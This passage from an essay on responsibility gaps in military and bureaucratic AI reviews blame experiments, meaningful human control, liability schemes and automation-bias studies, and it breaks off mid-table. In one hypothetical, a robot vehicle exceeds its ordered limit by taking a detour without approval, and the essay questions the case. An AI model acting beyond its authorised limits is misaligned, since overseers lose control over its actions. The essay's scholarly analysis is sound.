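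Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant the person was more responsible. In the all-human teams, the score measured the responsibility of one of the two employees. Some participants imagined themselves in that role, while others judged somebody else.

| Study | Participants | Person judged | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a human | Effect size (*d*) |
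|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified finances | 602 across both versions | Other | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2. Filing error | As above | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3. Irresponsible lending | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4. Discrimination | 601 across both versions | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4. Discrimination | As above | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

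The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two scores divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (For falsified finances, the paper gives the score with AI as both 64.59 and 65.59, but the lower figure fits its other results.)

In every comparison, participants placed more responsibility on the person who worked with AI, by 7 to 13 points. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants saw the AI as less free to choose. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 44 per cent of the effect. Threats to self-worth did not explain the effect in the third study, and neither did beliefs about the AI's mental abilities in the fourth.

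These results fit Elish's account, but the studies tested only part of it. Participants still gave the AI between 35 and 52 points, a substantial share of the blame. They also had to divide all the responsibility between two team members, so they could not assign any to the bank or the software supplier, or answer that nobody was responsible.

It is also unclear whether the extra blame was unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer, because participants had no reason to suspect either member. But if Matthias and Sparrow are right that a machine cannot deserve blame, giving the person more than half may not be a mistake. It would be unfair only if the person had too little control to deserve it, and the scenarios did not establish how much control the person had.

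The studies used a single setting and recorded opinions about imaginary cases, not decisions to punish anyone. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their plans before collecting data.

Other research suggests the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues on people's readiness to blame algorithms after an error, and a review by Bonnefon and colleagues for the claim that people blame AI more than a human for the same mistake. To explain the difference, Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers treated the person and the machine as separate actors, whereas a team prompts people to ask who had discretion. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the two descriptions directly. They also suggest that the effect might reverse if procedures tightly constrained the human, which is the caseworker's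 position and the case that matters most for Elish's argument.

### An answer owed to people

If the army and the major had taken every precaution the law requires, the drilling crew's families would probably have no legal claim. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks an account of responsibility limited to the law leaves out too much. In her September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she argues that debates about "responsible AI" concentrate on legal compliance and on turning responsibility into technical requirements, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical".

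Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people and regarding everyone affected by an act of force as a human being rather than a data point. She therefore wants governments to ask not only what would make a weapon lawful but also whether their present course is likely to lead to a more violent future. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics*, she warned that the erosion of ethics in war could spread to wider public life (Schwarz, 2025).

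One objection to Schwarz is that courts and armies can enforce rules about testing and precautions, whereas nobody can easily enforce a duty to regard people as human. Her question about future violence is also hard to answer for any single purchase of software. But people owe each other more than the law requires, and even Filler agrees that ethical conduct in war "cannot be reduced to technical compliance". Filler wants commanders with the judgement and conscience to use these systems well, while Schwarz also questions whether governments should be pursuing them in this way. Both positions suggest that someone should explain the strike to the drilling crew's families, even if no one broke the law.

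### Whether the gap matters

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are as troubling as they sound. He asks those who believe in the gaps to say more clearly when they occur, then challenges two reasons for worrying about them: their supposed bad consequences and Sparrow's claim about just war. His doubt has some intuitive appeal. Given a choice between a weapon that killed ten civilians and left an officer to blame, and one that killed two and left nobody to blame, most people living nearby would surely choose the second.

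Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the best account of the consequences. If designers and operators can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, could address part of this by giving the company a financial reason to be careful, but it would not give relatives an explanation of why someone died.

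Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument in which Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it lowered the overall risk, kept the risk to each person as small as possible, and failed as rarely as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what reasonable care requires. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but it is much less clear what the standards should be for people who design or use a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

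John Danaher, who wrote the earlier IEET post on plugging the responsibility gap, has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, where every option wrongs somebody and whoever decides has to live with it. Letting a machine choose could spare a doctor some of that burden, but only if everyone accepts that nobody will be as fully responsible as she would have been.

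This argument is more persuasive for the hospital than for the battlefield. The doctor cannot avoid the choice, whereas a commander can often hold fire, and the prospect of living with the deaths may help restrain him. Filler also believes that every option in war may leave a moral burden, but he wants leaders to carry it. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide which patients the machine will favour, so delegation moves part of the burden to an earlier and less visible decision.

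### Prohibition, reform or acceptance

The case for prohibition depends on every step of Sparrow's argument, including step 6. Someone who thinks harms without a culprit are regrettable but tolerable can accept steps 1 to 5 and still allow the weapons. Sparrow's conclusion applies only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so it does not rule out software whose recommendations an officer has the time and information to check. Step 6 is a principle about killing in war, so an argument for banning software in a benefits office would need a different premise, perhaps that a state may not cut a person's income without being able to explain why.

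If steps 1 to 5 are true, step 6 is false, and the benefits outweigh the harm, then the gap is acceptable. Simpson and Müller also require the risks to be fair to each person. Anyone who rejects step 3, as Himmelreich does, sees no gap to accept or close, but may still want better testing.

The case for reform requires only that people can change some causes of the gap, such as missing records, poor training or too little time to check. Reform is therefore the easiest conclusion to defend, and many who accept the gap argue for it. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, accepts that responsibility spreads across designers, operators and policymakers. He proposes naming the people accountable, auditing systems with tests that developers have not seen, setting different thresholds for deployment, and creating a NATO standard for evaluation. He considers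 how these measures might have changed eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that none would be enough by itself. He already knew what had gone wrong, which makes such judgements easier.

*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes that an actor take responsibility for decisions made by a machine that cannot bear it. If the actor can inspect the system and refuse to deploy it, this resembles a captain's responsibility for her ship. If the institution appoints the actor after buying the system and gives them no power to stop its use, it has only chosen in advance who will take the blame.

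## The view that responsibility must be designed in and shared out

Reformers accept that when people and machines make a decision together, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, but they think better design and organisation can prevent many such cases. Some want systems that people can understand and direct. Others want every engineer, manager and commander to know in advance what they will have to answer for. Some lawyers also want victims to be compensated even when nobody was at fault. An army or a benefits office could adopt all these proposals at once.

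### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats called for meaningful human control over weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop can merely press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

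Their definition adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone in trouble across the street, know he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour does not respond to reasons in the way responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a larger process, made up of the software and the people who design and use it, and derive two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

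**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose officers want to avoid killing children. Their software must report children at a target if, and only if, children are there, and it must do this across the range of situations it might encounter, not just in tests. A report of children must then change what the system does, because the officers' reason for holding fire now applies.

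A system can give correct answers for the wrong reason and then fail when conditions change. One image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies, but it learned to recognise snow because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The software that mistook a drilling truck for a rocket launcher may have had a similar weakness, if long tubes reliably indicated a launcher on the coast where the army tested it but not inland.

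**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. That understanding may have to come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot has no time to examine collision-avoidance software in an emergency, so he must check beforehand that it will let him do his duty. If the engineers made that check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

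Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. The relevant reasons may come from a legislator or designer instead of the operator. Tracking is a matter of degree, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that it depends more on how well a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons than on a direct causal link between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

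### One hiring decision, two versions

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies the framework to decision-support systems, using an example from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, makes the final hiring decisions at his company. A program that gives no reasons for its recommendations recommends that he reject an applicant called April, and he does. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it.

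The table compares this case with an invented version in which the company has done better.

| Condition | Failing version | Passing version |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | April's race and sex lower her rank | Only qualifications affect the rank, and testers who change an applicant's apparent race or sex get the same result |
| Tracking the reasons | The company wants the best candidate and the law forbids discrimination, but the ranking follows neither aim | When the company or the law changes the criteria, the ranking changes to match |
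| Tracing: understanding | Herbert sees a recommendation without reasons | Herbert sees which qualifications counted against April, and his training covered the program's common errors |
| Tracing: own responsibility | Herbert passes on the program's verdict | Herbert knows he will have to defend the rejection, and has the time and authority to overrule the program |

Kozlovski argues that in the failing version Herbert does not deserve blame, because he could not have known about the bias. He cannot properly answer for the decision either, since he can explain why he trusted the program but not why it rejected April. In the passing version he may still reject her, perhaps wrongly, but he can give an investigator reasons that concern April herself.

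The first version fails the tracing condition only if nobody else involved understood the problem. If an engineer at the supplier knew about the bias and kept quiet, responsibility traces to her. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A fair ranking that nobody understands meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. If Herbert knew about the bias and used the program anyway, tracing would succeed but tracking would fail, and he would clearly be to blame.

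### Checking whether control is real

Critics can object that these conditions are hard to verify. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) concedes that turning the concept into engineering practice is "far from trivial". Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that may never have arisen, and testers can try only some of them. Tracing requires a person to "understand" the system, which could mean knowing how it usually behaves or how it works inside. Kozlovski notes that the framework leaves this open on purpose, so that it can fit different settings. But this also allows a company to choose the easier reading.

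Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often do not settle which choice is right. Suppose Herbert has two finalists, one with more experience and the other with more original ideas. Neither is better overall, but they are not exactly equal either, because then one extra month of experience would decide between them, and it does not. The program will still rank one above the other, so it is unclear whose reasons the ranking follows. Engineers could give every reason a numerical weight, but that assumes experience and originality can be measured on the same scale, which is the point in doubt. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

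Reformers could reply that the program should show Herbert that the case is close and let him choose, so that the choice is his own. To verify a system, they can reasonably ask for evidence instead of proof. Testers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and auditors can count how often staff overrule the program and ask them why. These checks are better at exposing bad systems than at certifying good ones. One photograph of a husky in the snow is enough to reveal the classifier's mistake, but a thousand correct answers wouldn't rule it out, because the photographs might all have the usual backgrounds.

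### Command instead of control

Close supervision takes time and usually needs a working communications link, and an enemy will try to deny an army both. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, therefore propose that officers direct autonomous machines more like subordinates. Their model is mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. A leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who wanted commanders to leave machines instructions in advance, much as patients do for their doctors.

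They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, a delay it may accept without asking. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and going round it would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't arrive, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

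Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of disciplined initiative. But the commander approved it when it was already under way and the soldier was stable. Had the soldier died, the same choice might have looked like disobedience, and a vehicle cannot face a court martial as a human driver could. Approving an action afterwards would help even less with a weapon, because nobody can undo a strike that has landed.

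The story is also weak evidence that machines can fit into mission command. Robert Bunker had earlier given a mixed answer on whether machines could meet four of mission command's principles: shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with some qualifications, after considering a vehicle whose behaviour they invented, but they still answer "no" on mutual trust.

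Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of meaningful human control applies mainly to a narrow version of it. They define control as directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene, but tracking and tracing do not require a person to watch the whole journey. A vehicle that exceeds its limit to save a life may track its commander's reasons quite well. Tracing is less certain, because it depends on whether anyone understood beforehand what the vehicle would do if the radio failed. Hepworth and colleagues also maintain that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a machine, so they are closer to Filler than most reformers are. Like the reformers, though, they believe that armies have to build accountability into training, testing and orders.

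### A duty for each role

Drone swarms in disaster response raise the same problem of control, because one operator cannot direct every aircraft. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for a Dutch research project on such swarms, Longo (2026) suggests listing each role with its duties and the records that would show whether someone had fulfilled them. The report's main principle is that people should have only as much responsibility as their actual ability and authority allow.

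This table adapts Longo's example to the strike on the drilling truck. The last row, which is not in Longo's version, covers the integrator, the company or unit that connects the software to the drones and command network.

| Role | Duty | Records and checks | Question about the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show uncertainty faithfully and leave room for human judgement | Design reviews, tests, technical audits | Did the screen show that "drilling rig" was the software's second guess? |
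| Operator | Interpret the output and decide when to overrule it | Mission logs, reviews after the event | How did the major use her eight minutes? |
| Mission commander | Set the aims, limits and acceptable risk, and authorise use | Authorisation records, debriefs | Why did the colonel move the software inland? |
| Management | Provide training and procedures, and assign roles | Compliance reviews, organisational audits | Did the army require new tests for new terrain? |
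| Integrator | Make sure the parts work together where people will use them | Trial reports, records of changes | Did anyone try the system on footage from inland? |

The engineers' row matters because an operator may not be able to tell a good reading from a bad one. In one experiment that Longo cites, software estimated heart rates from drone video. Its overall error was 14.3 beats per minute, it failed in a third of the recordings, and blood, dirt and skin tone all affected its performance. If the screen shows rescuers only one figure for each casualty, they could send help to the wrong person without being careless.

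One objection is that when so many people share responsibility, it can end up that nobody is responsible. Longo describes how this happens: designers built only an early framework, data scientists only chose the best measures, quality inspectors found that the system met its requirements, managers relied on expert advice, and the operator points out that the system acted by itself. A table of responsibilities might just formalize these excuses.

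One reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others share it. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. Participants in the bank loan experiments had to divide 100 points between two teammates, but a disciplinary board can find that both the colonel and the engineers failed completely in their separate duties.

This reply works only if someone failed, because the table will not identify a culprit when everyone has been careful. It can still show who has to find and correct the cause, provided that one person, probably a senior manager, has the duty to deal with problems that no row covers.

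### Who can defend the conclusion

A table of duties does not show whether anyone on a team believed its conclusion. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a conclusion "unowned" if AI helped shape it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye thinks institutions focus too much on whether someone used AI and too little on whether anyone can defend the result.

In peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers, a reviewer can use AI and still own the judgement. She can form her own opinion and use AI to improve the wording. She can even adopt a criticism that a model suggested, provided she has checked it against the paper and can argue for it herself. But nobody owns the judgement if a reviewer submits criticisms that a model wrote and that he cannot evaluate. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to detect reviewers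 who had broken its strictest rules on AI, and then rejected hundreds of submissions. Such detection reveals little about which reviewers could have defended their reviews.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", a few important points at which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. In the drilling-truck case, the major would have to explain why she thought the truck was a launcher without simply repeating the software's score. If she could point to the tubes and the truck's route, she would own the judgement, even though she was wrong.

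This is a better question than whether she used AI, though a busy unit could treat it as a formality. Ye's short position paper is about peer review and journalism, and it does not test the checkpoints. It does identify a practical danger, which is that people hide their use of AI. Interviews in Chinese newsrooms showed that journalists often did so because colleagues might think them lazy. If officers or caseworkers fear the same reaction, they will hide the software's influence, and investigators will not know which judgements to question.

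In her January 2025 policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, criticises the habit of listing what people and machines each do better, then assigning tasks accordingly. Such lists treat these strengths as fixed, but working with AI changes how people think and can create new weaknesses. Bode describes the result as "distributed agency", meaning that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction and does not belong to the person or the machine alone.

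Bode places working practices on a spectrum by how much room they leave for human or machine agency. Suppose analysts at first use a program only to sort drone footage. After a few months they have so much footage that they look only at what the program flags, and later they draw up target lists from its flags alone. The practice has moved a long way towards machine agency, though nobody has changed the analysts' job descriptions.

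Bode recommends that armed forces recognise this effect, map where their practices lie on the spectrum, decide which movements along it are acceptable, and write guidelines to match. She suggests that machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. Even that distinction is hard to maintain in the example, because the way analysts processed the footage determined the targets. The spectrum has no unit, so two auditors might place the same practice differently. But her argument is a good reason for armies to revise a table of duties regularly instead of writing it once, when they buy the software.

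Bode wants people to keep a high-quality role in military decisions, and notes that international law must be addressed to humans. She does not conclude that machines should share the blame. Her account explains how people lose influence over a decision, but it does not determine who should compensate the victims.

### Payment without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, addresses compensation in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted under criminal law. She compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured many people and courts developed modern tort law in response.

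She proposes that states pay for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of armed conflict, without victims having to prove anyone was at fault. Prosecutors could still charge a person who committed a war crime. It makes sense for the state to pay, because it chose to use the weapon and has more money than any individual officer.

Crootof's 2016 scheme might not help the drilling crew's families if the army had taken every feasible precaution, because it covers only unlawful harm. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), she argues that states should pay for lawful harm to civilians as well. That would cover the families, but it would also make war much more expensive for the states that would have to agree to it.

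Compensation could also encourage care. Of the colonel's 200 strikes, about 12 would hit the wrong target. If each of those killed four civilians and the state had to pay $500,000 for every death, the expected bill would be $24 million. A $5 million trial that halved the errors would save $12 million, so it would be worth paying for. Under a rule based on fault, an army that had already taken the required precautions would have no financial reason to run the trial. A defence ministry may care less about money than a company does, but a government could strengthen the incentive by taking the payments from the budget of the programme that uses the software.

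The alternative is to hold the software's maker strictly liable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability, unlike criminal responsibility, requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control. A maker could therefore owe compensation for an error it could not have foreseen. Makers know their products best, can correct a flaw for every customer at once, and can include the cost of insurance in the price.

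But the maker did not move the software inland. If it were liable no matter how its customers used the software, the colonel would have less reason to test it in new terrain. The maker would also want a say in how the army used its product, which Anthropic has already sought in its dispute with the Pentagon. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. It seems better for the state to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the maker if the product was defective, so that the families do not have to wait while the two argue.

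Critics object that paying compensation does not hold anyone to blame. A rich state could treat it as a running cost, and relatives who want an explanation may find a cheque insulting. Reformers can answer that they never meant compensation to replace punishment. The money can cover a funeral or support a child even when nobody deserves to go to prison, and prosecutors can still pursue anyone who does.

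A problem with that answer is that if the families do not have to prove fault, the state can pay quickly and keep the logs closed. In a lawsuit based on fault, the victims' lawyers have to find out what went wrong, and may obtain logs and question witnesses. A war-torts scheme could require the state to give a written explanation with the money, so that the drilling crew's families would at least learn that nobody had tested the software inland.

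## Whether the human in the team really decides

A table of duties can list the officer who approves a strike, and a log can record her approval, but neither shows that her approval made any difference. Filler and Sparrow disagree about whether commanders can fairly be held responsible for such decisions. Part of their disagreement is factual, because researchers can observe how often people accept a machine's advice and whether they reject it when it is wrong.

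People can err by following a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have prevailed (automation bias), or by discarding its advice despite good reason to follow it (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates automation bias with two accidents in 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the system's output.

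### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. These included the United States and several of its allies, as well as China and Russia, where the samples covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The experiment had four stages:

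1. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.
3. A "team member" then recommended an answer. The researchers varied at random whether this was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.
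4. Participants kept their first answer or changed it. In some rounds they received no advice and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it. Participants who got every aircraft wrong in practice switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

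These percentages include people who were right to accept the suggestion, such as someone who had mistaken an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and was then correctly advised. The lower rate among people who knew most about AI could therefore reflect either better judgement or more stubbornness. A further analysis suggests better judgement for at least some of them. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI used an algorithm's advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased. The estimates for people who knew most about AI are also based on few participants, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to about 0.9.

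### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took part with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

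To separate good switching from bad, they looked at the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
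| Did not switch to a right answer on AI advice | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for this question because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and success in practice. Cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, while the public followed nearly one in five. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates do not overlap.

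Cadets also paid more attention than the comparable public did to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when its description inspired high confidence and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

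Kahn and colleagues conclude from the similar rates of rejected advice that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does little to reduce algorithm aversion, but their counts make this hard to accept. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the paper reports 516. The percentages therefore appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The analysis counts advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it, so a cadet who gave the right answer first and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Much of the supposed aversion may be agreement. This problem does not affect the finding about wrong advice, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer they had already given.

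Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets may have differed before they arrived, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they accept that those years partly explain cadets' greater exposure to AI. ChatGPT's release fell between the two surveys, which makes the comparison less reliable than they suggest. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, such as missing a threat because the software raised no alarm. Cadets are not yet officers, and the researchers want to repeat the test with sergeants and mid-career officers.

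A more serious difficulty is that all participants had to answer before they received any advice, so the experiment measures how readily people abandon a judgement they have already made. An analyst who opens a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form one of her own. She also gets used to a system that is usually right, whereas the experimental advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The rate of one in twelve may therefore underestimate the rate in a unit that has used a good system for months.

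### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of people approving a machine's recommendations in war concerns Lavender, the Israeli military's system for identifying Hamas suspects. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that human checks had often been a formality. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

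The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders had chosen to require.

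These accounts conflict less than they seem. The army described what its rules required, while the officer described what he did, and a rule can require an independent examination without determining how long it takes. An officer might also have had more than 20 seconds available and used only 20. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the level of confidence, the people who decided were senior commanders, who made one general decision in advance, and the officer at the screen applied it to one name after another. That would strengthen Filler's case for holding commanders responsible and weaken any claim that the final check protected people whom the software had wrongly named.

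Public evidence cannot show how typical the 20 seconds were. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has an interest in defending its procedures. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would be much better evidence than either side's account.

### What an approval button demonstrates

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA raised the problem of compressed review, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed how to audit decisions afterwards. The Tom Lantos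 Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, hosted the hearing. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists Abraham's article among the documents submitted for the record, which preserves his account without verifying it.

Mysyshyn's point holds regardless of what is true about Lavender. The log records the same click whether the officer was careful or careless, so the click cannot be evidence of care. It does show that a person had the formal power to refuse, which is enough for some purposes, such as identifying whom to question.

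In March 2026 a NATO centre of excellence for air power published *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026). It lists automation bias and over-trust in machine outputs among the risks of military AI, along with biased data and enemy deception. In response, it stresses the importance of keeping a human in the loop. That is a sensible safeguard against biased data, since a person may notice what the software has missed. It is a weaker safeguard against over-trust, because the person in the loop is the one who trusts too much. That person would also need something such as training, independent evidence or more time.

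Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a study by NATO's Science and Technology Organization that found broad agreement that meaningful human control will be necessary on future battlefields. A commander can't tell from this agreement whether her own unit has achieved such control.

### Minutes per recommendation

The time available for each check is one thing a commander can calculate before a system goes into service:

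**review time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items**

In a hypothetical unit, twelve reviewers work for eight hours, which gives them 5,760 minutes in total. If the software produces 480 recommendations, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If a new version produces 4,800, they can spend only 72 seconds on each, although the rules have not changed and an officer still approves every item.

Even 72 seconds is optimistic, because the formula assumes that reviewers take no breaks and that only one person looks at each item. If two people must approve every recommendation, each has 36 seconds. The unit would need 120 reviewers to restore the original 12 minutes.

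An average can also understate the time spent on hard cases. Suppose the answer is obvious for nine-tenths of the 4,800 items, and the reviewers can decide each of those in 20 seconds. That takes 24 hours of their combined time and leaves 72 hours for the other 480 items, or nine minutes each. This is a reasonable way to work if someone can reliably tell which cases are easy. If the software does the sorting, its mistakes may be among the items that get only 20 seconds.

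Armies buy such systems partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System with only 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Not all of those 2,000 people reviewed targets, so we can't tell from the comparison how much checking was lost. But if a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, each person must either check each target much less or leave most of the checking to the machine.

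Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises a more hopeful possibility, that in "a perfect world" people who hand technical detail to software can spend more time on larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law. Under the formula, they gain that time only if the number of recommendations does not grow to absorb it. The pace of American strikes on Iran in 2026 suggests that a military at war may prefer to spend the time on more targets.

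A real check takes time, but time alone is not enough. The caseworker who could not open the payroll record would have learned no more about the claim in two hours than in two minutes.

### A measure of the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, study this question by looking at results instead of working conditions. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposes a number between 0 and 1 for a person's causal responsibility in a human-machine team. They use the term to mean how much the person contributes to the outcome, which is not the same as blame.

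Let *Y* be the machine's classification, such as "target" or "not a target", and let *Z* be the action the team finally takes. When a machine classifies and a person makes the final choice, the measure is:

**human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)**

*H* stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. H(Z) is found by multiplying the probability of each possible action by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. If a team attacks half the time and holds fire half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If it always attacks, the entropy is 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, once an observer knows the machine's output. In this model, that remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

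Take another illustration. Half of the software's recommendations are to attack and half are to hold fire, and the officer follows 95 per cent of each kind. Her actions are then also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict her action with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

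Her share is therefore about 0.29. The same calculation gives other values when she follows the software more or less often.

| Recommendations followed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
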